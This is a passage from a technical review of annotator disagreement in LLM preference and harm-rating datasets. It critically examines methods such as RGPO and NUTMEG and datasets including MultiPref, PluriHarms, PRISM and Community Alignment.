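The test shows that it matters which annotator gave a label, and roughly how much. It does not identify which individual labels are noise, and it misses any difference the chosen statistic doesn't measure. A stricter test of stability is to predict a person's new judgments from her earlier ones.

### Reliability scores and the steady dissenter

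Most work on noisy labels instead scores the annotators. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) applies Dawid and Skene's method to preference pairs in a system called RGPO. RGPO assumes that each pair has one true preference, which can be A, B or a tie. Each annotator has a confusion matrix, a three-by-three table of the probability that she gives each label for each possible true preference.

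As in the original method, the algorithm alternates between inferring the true preferences from the tables and re-estimating the tables from those preferences. Once the values converge, an annotator's reliability is the average of the three table entries where her label matches the true preference.

Two annotators might each disagree with the panel on 30% of pairs for different reasons. One is careless and makes random mistakes. The other agrees with the panel about recipes and code but always prefers a refusal when a prompt mocks religion, and such prompts make up 30% of her pairs. If there are no ties and the disagreements fall evenly on A and B, the algorithm gives both annotators a reliability of about 0.7. If asked again, the careless annotator would repeat her answers 58% of the time, while the other would always repeat hers. The model cannot represent this difference because each annotator's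 table depends only on the supposed true preference, not on what the prompt is about. An annotator who reversed the panel on every pair would get a reliability of zero, and the algorithm would count her vote for B as evidence for A.

Huang and colleagues say that the true preference in their model is a statistical device, not an objectively correct answer, but RGPO still treats it as the correct answer in training. It drops pairs whose inferred preference is a tie and gives less weight to pairs on which reliable annotators disagree. On MultiPref, 29% of pairs are inferred ties, compared with 12% under a plain vote, so RGPO discards many of the divided pairs.

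RGPO is the best current case for treating deviations mainly as errors, and its results are fairly good. Huang and colleagues tested it with two base models, two datasets and three training methods, including direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the assistant on preference pairs without a separate reward model. Adding RGPO raised the assistant's length-corrected win rate against a GPT-4 model in all 12 combinations on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of general conversation. It also raised the win rate in 10 of the 12 on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct trained on MultiPref, adding RGPO to DPO raised the Arena-Hard win rate from 43.7% to 46.6%.

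It is less clear that the gains came from knowing who is reliable. In that same setting, dropping the pairs that annotators felt least confident about, without using reliability scores, raised the rate to 45.2%, about half of the improvement. HelpSteer2 also has no annotator identities, so Huang and colleagues scored positions in its list of annotations instead of people. Disputed samples got extra annotators, which could make later positions look different even if the people were all alike. RGPO's largest gains also came on that dataset, with a training method that had left the assistant worse than before training.

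Both benchmarks use a language model as the judge, so an assistant that served the outvoted annotators worse would not score lower for it. Better scores show that discounting contested pairs can improve benchmark performance, but not that the annotators who dissented made mistakes.

*NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) still scores each annotator's reliability but no longer assumes that each item has a single true label. Its model needs a group for each annotator, such as an age band or a cluster of people who label alike, and allows each group its own true label for every item. It assumes that an annotator gives her group's label with some probability, called her competence, and otherwise answers from personal habit, regardless of the item. The model estimates both the group labels and each annotator's competence. If it groups annotators by religion, and the religious annotators all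 prefer the refusal, the dissenter is scored as fully competent while the careless annotator still scores low. If it groups them by gender, the dissenter may look unreliable again.

The simulations had 150 annotators, a fifth of them in a minority group, and five labels per item. NUTMEG's estimates of annotator competence correlated with the true values at 0.81, compared with 0.58 for MACE, an older model that assumes one truth per item. The test favored NUTMEG because the simulated annotators fit its assumption that everyone in a group shares a single view. Even so, the views of small groups were hard to recover. Five labels per item were enough for 92% accuracy on the views of a minority that made up 30% of annotators, but for a minority of 10% the model would have needed more than 15. Much of this difficulty comes from sampling, since with random assignment about 59% of five-person panels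 include nobody from a group that makes up 10% of the pool.

Ivey and colleagues also tested NUTMEG on real labels, grouping annotators by gender, age, race and education. Classifiers trained on NUTMEG's labels predicted each group's judgments of politeness better than classifiers trained on merged or raw labels. For offensiveness, the researchers found no significant difference. They suspect that judgments of offensiveness didn't vary systematically with these groups, even though the examples were highly subjective. In that case NUTMEG, like RGPO, treats personal disagreement as error, though it does so within each group.

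RGPO and NUTMEG can give the same dissenter very different scores, and neither uses repeated judgments, which could show which score is right. A developer could check by asking low-scoring annotators to judge again a sample of the pairs on which they deviated. Someone who slips at random on 30% of pairs would repeat the deviating answer only about 30% of the time, while a steady dissenter would nearly always repeat it.

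## What annotators disagree about and who disagrees

If an annotator judges the same pair twice and disagrees with the consensus both times, her disagreement is probably stable, but its cause is still unknown. She may like short answers, or she may think the assistant should have refused. Zhang and colleagues read pairs from MultiPref and HelpSteer2 on which annotators had disagreed and tried to work out the cause of each disagreement.

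### Ten causes of disagreement

They identified ten causes of disagreement in 100 randomly chosen diverging pairs from each dataset, and sorted the causes into four classes. A pair can have several causes, so the percentages add up to about 160% in each dataset.

| Class | Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unclear task | The prompt allows several readings | 20% | 22% |
| Response style | Verbosity | 38% | 44% |
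| Response style | Format | 20% | 32% |
| Response style | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Response style | Complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | The model's capabilities | 4% | 4% |
| Refusals | Complying versus refusing | 5% | 4% |
| Refusals | One refusal versus another | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | False, broken or mistaken output | 14% | 24% |

Verbosity is the most common cause of disagreement in both datasets. One MultiPref prompt asks whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. The first response lists factors to consider in 356 words, while the second says in 53 words that it depends on the recipient's taste. Neither is wrong, and annotators can disagree simply because some want more help deciding than others.

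In one HelpSteer2 pair, the user writes "Pretend you are a postgresql server" (PostgreSQL is a database program). One response introduces itself as a robust and scalable server. The other prints the program's command prompt and waits for input. The user could have wanted either, so an annotator has to guess which one before rating the responses.

A third pair involves values more directly. The user asks for acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet. One response rejects physical discipline, and the other describes some methods. An annotator's choice may depend on what she thinks people owe animals, or on whether she thinks an assistant should correct its user.

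To check the categories, three of the paper's authors independently labeled 50 new pairs from each dataset. Cohen's kappa for choosing exactly the same set of causes was 0.59 on MultiPref and 0.58 on HelpSteer2. Krippendorff's alpha, which they computed with partial credit for overlapping sets, was 0.68 and 0.62. This is moderate agreement, so the percentages are rough. With only 100 pairs, a share of 38% also has a margin of error of almost ten points, so the gap between 38% and 44% for verbosity could be due to chance.

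Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual preferences rather than annotator error. Their taxonomy can't establish that, because it has no category for an annotator who wasn't paying attention. Its "errors" class covers mistakes in the responses, which some annotators miss or take less seriously than others. In one such pair, the user asks for an efficient way to find a generator of a group in number theory, and one response recommends the Sieve of Eratosthenes, which lists prime numbers and does not solve the problem. Few annotators would know that. If an annotator had clicked at random on the necklace pair, a reader looking for a cause could still reasonably attribute the disagreement to verbosity, because one response has 356 words and the other has 53. The taxonomy therefore describes differences between responses that people could disagree about, but it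 doesn't show whether the same people would disagree again.

The taxonomy also has no category for pairs with almost no difference between the responses. *Beyond the Binary* (Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues, 2024) uses a simpler scheme that includes them, sorting pairs by whether the prompt has more than one correct answer and whether the two responses are paraphrases of each other. Three annotators sorted 150 pairs, 25 from each of six preference datasets. By majority vote, 106 pairs had prompts with more than one correct answer, and 26 had indistinguishable responses. The pairs were not selected for disagreement, so the counts show how often pairs leave room for disagreement, not how often annotators disagreed. But if about one pair in six consists of paraphrases, some deviations from the consensus label will come from annotators who had no real preference and had to pick something.

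### Why style dominates

Zhang and colleagues estimate that factors such as verbosity, complexity and the reading of an unclear prompt influence more than 75% of the disagreements. Even if all of those disagreements were stable, most would concern taste or the interpretation of the task, and few would concern what is good or harmful. Evidence that annotators' disagreement is more than noise therefore does not yet show that their values conflict.

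Value differences are most likely to appear in disagreements about refusals. A pair can have several causes, so the table gives only a range for the share of diverging pairs that involve a refusal, from 20% to 45% in MultiPref and from 4% to 8% in HelpSteer2. The difference probably comes from the prompts. MultiPref includes some from Anthropic's harmlessness data, which people wrote to provoke harmful answers, while safety did not come up as a cause in the HelpSteer2 sample. Even in MultiPref, many of these splits are between two refusals, where annotators may simply dislike a preachy tone. The share of disagreement that concerns values depends heavily on which prompts the developer collects, so no single figure holds for preference data in general.

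Disagreement also depends on the responses, because annotators can only express a difference in values if the candidate responses differ in values. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) show in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* that the candidates often don't. In their example, a user writes "I'm struggling with a loss". Some people would like a reply that affirms their faith, and others would like a secular one. If the model offers two secular replies, a religious annotator and an atheist may well pick the same one, and the data will record agreement.

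The team, mostly at Meta, measured values on two dimensions that the political scientists Inglehart and Welzel derived from the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional values (religion and tradition) to secular-rational values (reason and social change). The other runs from survival values (economic and physical security) to self-expression values (individual autonomy). For everyday prompts, the researchers first sampled sets of four responses independently from a model, as is usual. On average across models, only 15% of the sets contained a response leaning towards traditional values, and 30% contained one leaning towards survival values. When they instead asked a model to write four responses together "that represent diverse values", the shares rose to 60% and 53%.

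Variation among the candidate responses affects what training can achieve. The researchers tried to steer models towards each of the four values with preference data. When the candidates were sampled independently, even from 21 different models, the fine-tuned models beat the originals only about half the time, as expected by chance. When the candidates were deliberately varied, the fine-tuned models won about 70% to 90% of comparisons. A language model both chose the preferred responses and judged the results, so the experiments show the effect of the candidates but not how people would choose.

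Zhang, Milli and colleagues then used varied candidate responses to collect Community Alignment, an open dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 annotators in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Two thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. For each of 2,582 prompts, at least ten people judged the same candidates, so researchers can study how annotators split on individual items. Annotators explained 44% of their choices in writing. The median annotator made 67 comparisons, enough to look for habits that persist across prompts.

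Style may therefore dominate the taxonomy partly because the models behind MultiPref and HelpSteer2 rarely produced responses that differed in values. Nobody has tested this directly, for instance by applying the same taxonomy to the disagreements in Community Alignment. Varied candidate responses can also make annotators look more divided than they would be over the responses an assistant normally gives, because a disagreement rate depends on the responses being compared as well as the people judging them.

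### Judgments of harm

Questions about harm are more likely to bring out values than questions about necklaces. *PLURIHARMS* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026) presents a dataset built to study disagreement, in which 100 people in the United States each rated the potential harm of the same 150 prompts from 0 to 100. The annotators imagined that an AI assistant would answer each prompt helpfully and accurately. The researchers used a question about today's weather in Seattle to mark the bottom of the scale and a request for help with trafficking children to mark the top, and told annotators to place everything else according to their own values.

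To find borderline cases, the researchers used a language model to rewrite 5,692 seed prompts at eleven levels of intended harm, from benign to clearly harmful. A search algorithm then picked 150 of the resulting 62,612 prompts, favoring the middle levels and a broad mix of topics. The intended levels correlated with people's ratings at 0.59, and annotators differed most at the middle-to-high levels. One contested prompt was a question about which objects are mentioned most often in the academic literature on self-harm. It could come from a student writing an essay or from someone at risk of self-harm.

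Unlike in preference data, people in PluriHarms rated prompts rather than responses, and gave scores rather than choosing between two options. Because the prompts were chosen to be contested, the amount of disagreement doesn't show how much people disagree about ordinary requests. But everyone rated every prompt, so differences between people can't come from some of them having received harder prompts.

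Li and colleagues asked which features of the prompts and of the people predict the ratings. They report R², the share of the variance in ratings that a set of predictors accounts for:

| Predictors | R² |
|---|---|
| Features of the prompt | 0.273 |
| Traits of the annotator | 0.023 |
| Traits and their interactions with each other | 0.069 |

The prompt features include language models' labels for the kinds of harmful action, effect and human value that a prompt involves. Prompts that involved child harm, self-harm or crime got higher ratings, and those that involved psychological or social harm got lower ones, other features being equal.

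The traits include answers to ten background questions, on topics such as age, education and politics, and three broad factors that the researchers extracted from questionnaires on values, morality, empathy and familiarity with AI. People who had experienced more toxicity online, or who used social media more often, gave higher ratings. Annotators who were more educated, male or liberal gave lower ones. Race, income, sexual orientation and the importance of religion did not help predict the ratings on their own. Some traits mattered more in combination. For example, ratings differed more by politics among people who had experienced more toxicity online.

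### What the small figures mean

Who the annotator is may matter more than the R² of 0.023 suggests, because a trait has a single value per person and in this model can only move all 150 of that person's ratings up or down together. In the additive model of ratings, traits can account for how severe a person is in general (the annotator effect a_i), but not for which prompts that person finds worse than other people do (the annotator-by-item effect d_ij).

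Religion could determine how every annotator rates every prompt and still have an R² of zero as a model's only predictor. Suppose half of the prompts concern drugs and half concern insults. If religious annotators rate every drug prompt 80 and every insult prompt 20, and everyone else does the opposite, both groups average 50. Adding interactions between traits doesn't help, because a combination such as "religious and over 60" is also fixed for each person, so the 0.069 has the same ceiling as the 0.023.

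Li and colleagues also write that the design limits what traits can explain, since most of the variation is between prompts. They fitted a model in which traits could change the weight of particular prompt features, and found many such effects, all small. Race, sexual orientation and political affiliation were each associated with a somewhat different weight on child harm, and people who leaned towards authority and power reacted more strongly to sexual content. The real data are therefore very different from the hypothetical case of drugs and insults, at least for the traits they measured.

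People can also differ in ways that no questionnaire captured. If every annotator had her own ranking of harms, unrelated to her age, schooling or politics, those traits would not predict ratings, but ratings would still vary widely between people. PluriHarms provides some evidence of this. Language models predict an annotator's ratings better after seeing her earlier ratings than after seeing the group's average, though part of the gain may come from learning how she uses the scale.

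The figures could also be too high. The model with interactions uses 24 predictors for only 100 annotators. Even if those predictors had no connection to the ratings, they would account for about 24/99, or 24%, of the variance between the annotators' averages. If differences between those averages made up a fifth of the total variance, chance alone would give an R² of about 0.05, most of the reported 0.069. The prompt features have a similar problem, because 42 of them describe only 150 prompts. The trait models also make the results look more certain than they are. They include a separate effect for each prompt but none for each annotator, so they treat one person's 150 ratings as independent evidence about that person's traits.

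The safest reading is that common demographic and psychological traits only weakly predict how severely a person judges harm. Measuring how much individuals differ would require the variances of a_i and d_ij. PluriHarms could provide the variance of a_i, but it can't separate the variance of d_ij from noise because each person rated each prompt only once.

### Differences within and between groups

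A trait such as nationality can be nearly useless for predicting an individual's choice and still change the consensus label. Suppose that 60% of people in one country prefer response A to response B, and 40% do in another country of the same size. Two people from the same country disagree 48% of the time (2 × 0.6 × 0.4), and two people from different countries disagree 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). Nationality accounts for only 4% of the variance in choices, and the rest is within each country. Yet the consensus label is A in the first country and B in the second.

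Real surveys also find wide variation within countries. Before collecting Community Alignment, Zhang, Milli and colleagues had the polling company YouGov recruit nationally representative samples in the same five countries, 15,000 people in all. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts and chose among four responses. For most prompts, two responses expressed opposite values on one of the Inglehart-Welzel dimensions, one was balanced, and one was a Llama model's default answer. The researchers scored each person on both dimensions by averaging their choices. In every country, most people were near the middle, but a substantial share fell clearly into each of the four combinations of values. Almost all of the 21 language models they tested in English fell into one combination, secular and self-expressive, and only 41% of people had scores within the models' range.

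Some of that spread must be noise. About 70% of the prompts concerned these two dimensions. If they were evenly divided, each person made around seven choices per dimension, and fewer once the researchers dropped choices of the default answer. If the two poles are scored as 0 and 1 and the balanced response as 0.5, people who picked among the three at random would also cluster around 0.5, with a standard deviation of about 0.15 after seven choices, and some would land in every combination. Scoring each person on two halves of their prompts would show how much of the spread is stable. The contrast with the models is easier to trust, because random choice by people would not explain why 21 models lean the same way.

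To compare groups on individual items, researchers need many ratings of each item from each group. Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *DICES Dataset*, collected such ratings for the safety of conversations between people and chatbots, arguing that earlier safety work had neglected differences between populations. According to *A Standardized Machine-readable Dataset Documentation Format for Responsible AI* (2024), raters judged harm, bias, misinformation, political content and violations of safety policy. According to *SimBench* (2025), the larger part of the dataset has 990 conversations in which people tried to draw out bad responses, and 173 raters balanced by gender and between the United States and India. On average, 72 people answered each question.

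Seventy-two raters per conversation is far more than the four labels per pair in MultiPref or the three to five in HelpSteer2, and preference data usually have only one label per pair. With 72 raters, an even split has a margin of error of about 12 percentage points. With three, a two-to-one vote hardly shows whether raters in general are evenly split or nearly unanimous. Comparing India and the United States is harder because each contributes only about 36 ratings per conversation, so a gap between them would have to reach about 23 points before chance became an unlikely explanation. Averaging over all 990 conversations can reveal much smaller gaps, but it would cancel out cases where Indians are more worried about one conversation and Americans about another.

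*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) has a much wider range of participants but hardly any shared items. Its 1,500 participants are English speakers born in 75 countries, and its samples from the United Kingdom and the United States roughly match the census. Participants filled in a survey about themselves and then held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models. They wrote their own prompts, sometimes on any subject and sometimes on their values or a controversial matter. Up to four models answered the first message, and the participant rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The researchers told the models to stay within 50 words, which largely removes verbosity, the most common cause of disagreement in Zhang and colleagues' taxonomy.

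Survey participants agreed that a model should be factual, fluent and helpful, with average importance ratings between 86 and 89 out of 100. They disagreed about whether it should reflect their own values, with ratings that averaged 54 and varied widely.

Background partly predicted what people talked about. After adjusting for the type of conversation, Kirk and colleagues found that 11% of the links they tested between identity and topic were significant at the 1% level. Older people asked more about elections and travel, and Americans asked more about abortion than people from any other region. But most clusters of similar prompts came from people with a mixture of backgrounds. Seven religious and seven irreligious participants asked whether God exists, and Kirk and colleagues report that people's preferences still differed when the prompt was the same. However, participants with the same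 prompt usually saw answers from different models, so the comparison is less controlled than if several people had judged the same pair of answers.

The ranking of the models also changed with the people and the subject. Google's PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among participants in the United States than it did overall, and a small Mistral model ranked seven places higher in Africa. Some of these shifts are probably sampling error, since random samples of 100 participants also produced quite different rankings. In the US sample, the most popular model came first only 45% of the time when it appeared with three others, while a random pick would come first 25% of the time. Kirk and colleagues infer that no single model will satisfy everyone. That may be true, but the 45% figure could arise even if everyone had the same tastes, because models also do better on some subjects than on others.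 Zephyr, a small model, did well on controversial subjects and poorly in unguided conversations, and Claude 2 did the reverse.

Their simulations of who chooses the model are more informative about groups. Kirk and colleagues repeatedly drew a panel from the US or UK sample, gave everyone the model the panel rated highest, and measured how much other people liked it. On average, small panels chose worse models than large ones. In the United States, all-male panels chose models that suited the whole population less well than those chosen by mixed panels. Panels of 100 white Americans chose models that the population liked slightly more on average than those chosen by representative panels of the same size, but these models served non-white participants worse.

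## How much disagreement comes from the question asked

An annotator who compares two greetings has to give an answer even if she has never cared how a chatbot says hello. Reward modeling treats that answer as a preference, perhaps a noisy one. In *Position*, a 2026 paper for the machine learning conference ICML, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues argue that many annotations express no settled preference. They want developers to check for this before deciding how to merge labels or model differences between people.

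### Answers without opinions

The argument comes from survey research, where the political scientist Philip Converse found in 1964 that people's answers to the same political questions at different times were often only weakly correlated. Many respondents apparently had no opinion but answered anyway, to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Such answers are called non-attitudes. Adding an "I don't know" option to a survey can greatly change the distribution of answers.

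The psychologist Paul Slovic argued in 1995 that people often construct a preference when asked for one, using whichever considerations seem relevant at that moment. Some people choose A over B but then rate B higher, and people choose differently when a treatment is described as having a "90% survival rate" rather than a "10% mortality rate". Constructed preferences still contain some information, because the considerations behind them may matter to the person, but a different wording can bring different considerations to mind.

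Ghafouri and colleagues sort annotations into four categories. In the examples, each pair or trio of PRISM scores came from one person judging the same response to the same prompt.

| Category | Meaning | Example | Suggested treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | No preference, but an answer anyway | A routine reply to "Hello": 10, 50 and 100 | Exclude or give less weight |
| Constructed preference | A preference built on the spot | A neutral reply on whether Kanye West is a good role model: 87 and 54 | Improve the question and interpret with caution |
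| Measurement artifact | Confusion about the task, or inattention | A reply that only repeated the user's message: 47 and 1 | Fix the task or screen annotators |
| Genuine preference | A real taste or value, perhaps not fully settled | A reply agreeing that nobody who leads an insurrection can be good: 63 and 85 | Use for training |

An annotator who chooses A in 75% of contexts may have a weak preference for A, and Ghafouri and colleagues accept that training on such a preference can be reasonable. But an annotator who tends to pick whichever response appears first could also choose A 75% of the time. A reward model should learn from the weak preference and ignore the order effect, and the percentage alone isn't enough to tell which one produced the choices.

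Consistency checks also miss differences in how annotators read a word such as "helpful", because each annotator can apply their own reading every time. To find these differences, Ghafouri and colleagues recommend interviewing annotators or testing whether the same item works differently in different groups. If annotators disagree because of the wording, the developer should improve the question rather than personalize the model, which makes sense only if people's values differ.

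### Different scores for similar prompts

Ghafouri and colleagues compared the ratings each person gave to similar prompts. They counted a pair of ratings as inconsistent if the scores were at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. In total, 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (19.9%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (35.7%) were inconsistent.

Neither figure cleanly measures how often people contradict themselves. The 673 PluriHarms pairs of ratings come from only seven pairs of prompts, each rated by up to 100 people. In four of the seven, Ghafouri and colleagues expected people to rate one prompt as more harmful. In one of these, for example, the first prompt asks for a story about children tormenting a cat, and the second asks for a more graphic version with injuries. In their appendix, they count an annotator as consistent if she rates the worse prompt more than 15 points higher, which is true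 of about 106 of the 240 "inconsistent" pairs. Counting those as consistent lowers the rate to about 20%.

The PRISM figure has a similar problem. Only 65 of the 136 inconsistent pairs involved identical responses. In the other 71, a participant may have liked one answer better than another. An appendix gives a much higher rate for PRISM, 54.9% of 43,933 pairs, at the same similarity threshold. Most of those pairs are probably different answers to the same message, which participants were supposed to score differently. PRISM has 8,011 conversations, each with up to four answers to the opening message. That makes up to six pairs per conversation, or at most about 48,000 in total.

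These criticisms rest on the paper's own numbers, but Ghafouri and colleagues don't make them. In their next test, they took the 44 inconsistent PRISM pairs with the same prompt, response and model, and classified 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as measurement artifacts and 1 as a genuine but unsettled preference. They acknowledge the test's main limitation: they selected only pairs whose scores differed by at least 15 points, so the shares don't measure how common each category is among annotations in general. Someone with a firm preference would score the same response similarly both times and never enter the sample. The paper also doesn't report how many identical items people rated consistently. If participants rated 400 identical items twice, 44 inconsistent pairs would be 11%, and if they rated 60, it would be 73%.

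All 25 non-attitudes involved either small talk, such as greetings and thanks, or factual questions. Ghafouri and colleagues take this strong link between content and category as support for their taxonomy. However, their main criterion for a non-attitude was that the content gave no plausible basis for a preference, so small talk was almost certain to qualify. Only four of the 44 pairs involved contested values, and none of them was a non-attitude, so the test provides little support for the paper's broader claim that such failures are common in judgments about values.

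A participant may also have had a reason to score the same greeting differently. PRISM participants rated opening responses alongside those of other models, so a plain "Hi there!" might deserve 50 next to similar replies and less next to a more inviting one. The classification doesn't account for the other responses on the screen.

### The same request in different words

The remaining three pairs of PluriHarms prompts give a more direct test, because Ghafouri and colleagues judged the two prompts in each pair to be the same request in different words. Of 281 pairs of ratings, 16.7% were more than 30 points apart. One pair of prompts asked about manipulating a nuclear reactor's boron controls. The first version mentioned ignoring alarms, and the second mentioned suppressing automatic shutdown. One annotator rated the first 100 and the second 0.

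| Prompt pair | Average ratings | More than 30 points apart |
|---|---|---|
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 and 6.2 | 5.0% |
| Finding weaknesses in an app | 48.2 and 49.3 | 22.2% |
| Manipulating a nuclear reactor | 79.6 and 64.7 | 24.2% |

Ghafouri and colleagues attribute the large gaps to wording and classify them as constructed preferences. For the app prompts, the averages hardly differ, so individual ratings must have moved in both directions by similar amounts. Each wording may have alarmed different people, or the shifts may be ordinary noise. PluriHarms has no repeated prompts, so we don't know how often an annotator's rating would move by 30 points if the wording stayed the same.

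The reactor prompts show a shift in one direction, but they may not be equivalent. To an annotator who knows little about reactors, overriding controls to raise reactivity rapidly may sound like sabotage, while maximizing power output may sound like engineering. Li and colleagues had a language model write variants of each seed prompt and kept up to two, each at a different level of harm. If the two reactor prompts share a seed, as their wording suggests, the model wrote one of them to be more harmful.

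Ghafouri and colleagues concede that a single researcher judged which prompts were equivalent and that other people could disagree. In their survey, about 13% of the 15 participants, or roughly two people, scored equivalent content at least 15 points apart.

### The inconsistency ratio

The paper's most consequential claim is that removing inconsistent annotators changes which prompts count as harmful. Here Ghafouri and colleagues used a different measure of inconsistency. Three language models assigned the PluriHarms prompts to harm themes, such as child harm or privacy. For each annotator and each theme with at least five prompts, they computed

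inconsistency ratio = variance of her ratings within the theme / expected variance of equally many prompts drawn at random from all her ratings

Ghafouri and colleagues divide the variation in an annotator's harm ratings within a theme by the variation across random prompts. They interpret a ratio well below 1 as a sign of structured or stable preferences, while a ratio near 1 suggests weak or absent ones. Most annotators had average ratios below 1. Annotators with higher ratios tended to give lower harm ratings (a correlation of −0.65), and the half with the lower ratios rated prompts 13.2 points more harmful on average than the other half. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistent annotators tend to judge more permissively.

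A major weakness, which the paper doesn't discuss, is that the ratio never compares two judgments of the same prompt, so it can penalize people for distinguishing mild prompts from severe ones. Suppose a set of 100 prompts has 20 harmless ones and ten on each of eight themes, five mild and five severe. One annotator rates every themed prompt 90 and the harmless ones 0. Another gives the same ratings, except that they rate the mild prompts 10.

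| | Average rating | Inconsistency ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Rates mild and severe prompts alike | 72 | 0 |
| Separates mild from severe | 40 | about 1.05 |

Both might give the same ratings tomorrow, but by this measure the second appears to have hardly any preferences. She also has the lower average rating, so the example reproduces the reported link between inconsistency and permissiveness even if both annotators are perfectly consistent. Dividing by an annotator's baseline corrects for how widely she uses the scale, but it doesn't fix this problem. The problem is likely to matter in PluriHarms, whose prompts were chosen to range from mild to severe.

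In the paper's statistical model, the ratio appears to depend more on the prompts than on the people. About half of the variance in the ratio is between harm themes, and only about 11% is between annotators. This would be expected if some themes contain a wider range of severity than others, although people could also have less settled views on some themes. Annotators' demographic and psychological traits predicted almost none of the variance.

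To see how filtering annotators affects labels, Ghafouri and colleagues simulated panels of five annotators and called a prompt harmful if most of the panel rated it above 50. They report that excluding high-inconsistency annotators flipped the majority label for 18.6% of prompts, but their appendix gives 17 of 150 prompts, or 11%. Using only the high-inconsistency half flipped 11. The two counts add up to 28, or 18.7% of 150, so the 18.6% figure may combine both comparisons, but the paper doesn't explain it.

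In either case, the filter removed half of the annotators, and the remaining half rated prompts as more harmful. That would flip labels near the cutoff even if every annotator were consistent. Comparing this filter with one that removed a random half, or one that removed a half who contradicted themselves on repeated prompts, would show whether inconsistency matters. Ghafouri and colleagues report neither comparison and leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model.

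### Replies to objections

They do respond to several other objections, including that the inconsistencies could just reflect inattention. They reply that the inconsistencies persist among annotators who pass attention checks, and vary with wording and content. But passing an attention check doesn't guarantee attention throughout a long task, and the paper gives no separate figures for those annotators.

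Another objection is that better noise models could handle the problem, such as ones with parameters for each annotator and item. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that such models could fit the inconsistencies, but argue that the four categories need different treatment. An extra parameter can lower the weight of a confusing item, but the developer still wouldn't know to rewrite the item. This is a good reason to find out why annotators contradict themselves, even if the paper's figures for the share in each category are unreliable.

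They also think consistency checks are affordable. If five annotators each rate 2,000 items at $0.50 per rating, repeating 5% of the items adds $250 to the $5,000 budget. Those repeats could identify people who answer almost at random, but they wouldn't distinguish non-attitudes from constructed preferences.

The "Hello" example shows that some annotations have little to do with a stable preference. The survey research makes it plausible that this happens often, but the experiments don't establish how often in preference data. For greetings and other routine content, Ghafouri and colleagues suggest asking only whether a response is acceptable, which avoids asking people for fine distinctions they don't make.

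### When a forced choice hides agreement

Asking whether each response is acceptable can also reveal agreement that a forced choice would hide. Suppose three annotators find responses A and B equally good but have to choose one. If they choose at random, they will split two to one 75% of the time, and the data will show a consensus and a dissenter even though nobody objects to either response.

In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 20 people in Malaysia to judge whether language models' responses were acceptable. The 107 prompts were inspired by Malaysian online discussions and covered subjects such as religion, language and regional identity. Each prompt had three responses from different models, and three participants marked each response as acceptable or not. They could accept all three or none.

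For 85 of the 107 prompts (79%), at least two responses were acceptable to a majority of participants. One prompt concerned expressing solidarity with Gaza at work. All three participants accepted a response with pragmatic advice, and two also accepted one that balanced moral principles against career obligations. A method that keeps only the most accepted response would discard the second, even though a majority accepted it.

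The 79% is weaker evidence of a hidden consensus than it seems. Participants accepted 625 of 963 responses, or 65%. If every acceptance were an independent event with that probability, the results would look almost the same:

| Responses a majority accepted | Observed | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Two or three | 79% | 80% |
| One | 20% | 17% |
| None | 1% | 2% |

Under a stricter rule, which counts a response only if all three participants accepted it, 21.5% of prompts had more than one accepted response, compared with 18% expected by chance. The high share therefore mostly reflects how readily participants accepted responses, and is weak evidence of whether they agreed on which ones to accept.

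Chua and colleagues consider whether participants accepted responses indiscriminately, and reply that those who accepted more were no less likely to side with the majority. But each participant's own vote counts towards that majority. If all three participants accepted 65% of responses at random, someone who accepted a response would be in the majority 88% of the time, because only one of the other two would need to accept it too.

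The finding about individuals is more solid. In 70% of cases, a participant accepted more than one of the three responses to a prompt. Participants may still have had a favorite, since a person can accept two answers and strongly prefer one. Chua and colleagues never asked participants to choose, so the study can't show how often a forced choice would have produced disagreement. They inferred each prompt's winner from the number of acceptances, and 44 prompts had a tie for first place.

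The study is also small and, as Chua and colleagues say, not representative of Malaysia. With three raters per prompt, one person's judgment often decides whether a response has a majority. The models were supposed to agree, disagree or take a balanced position, but on sensitive prompts they sometimes all gave cautious answers, which probably made it easier for raters to accept several responses. Chua and colleagues didn't train a reward model, so they haven't shown that discarding acceptable responses changes how an assistant behaves.

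### Ratings, choices and other formats

Testing whether the question format changes what people disagree about requires the same annotators to judge the same responses in more than one format. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, did this with 33 computer science students and 720 preference pairs from Anthropic's helpful and harmless data. The students rated each response from 1 to 5 and, at a different point, compared the two directly, with "no preference" as an option. Two students judged each pair.

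When the separate ratings were converted into preferences, two students gave the same preference 54% of the time, compared with 59% for direct comparisons. Kappa was 0.38 for ratings and 0.40 for comparisons, so neither format clearly produced more agreement, although developers often collect comparisons because they believe them to be more reliable.

However, the formats did not produce the same labels. The preference implied by a student's ratings matched the same student's direct choice 60% of the time, barely more often than two different students agreed in the direct comparison. The advantage for self-agreement is clearer when measured by kappa (0.50), which here gives partial credit when only one of the two answers was "no preference".

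The two students also disagreed on different pairs in each format. Dsouza and Kovatchev measured how far apart the students' answers were on each pair and found a correlation of only 0.2 between formats. The sets of most disputed pairs had an overlap of 0.25, where 1 means identical sets and chance would give roughly 0.11 to 0.15. The researchers conclude that disagreement depends more on the design of the task than on the individual pairs.

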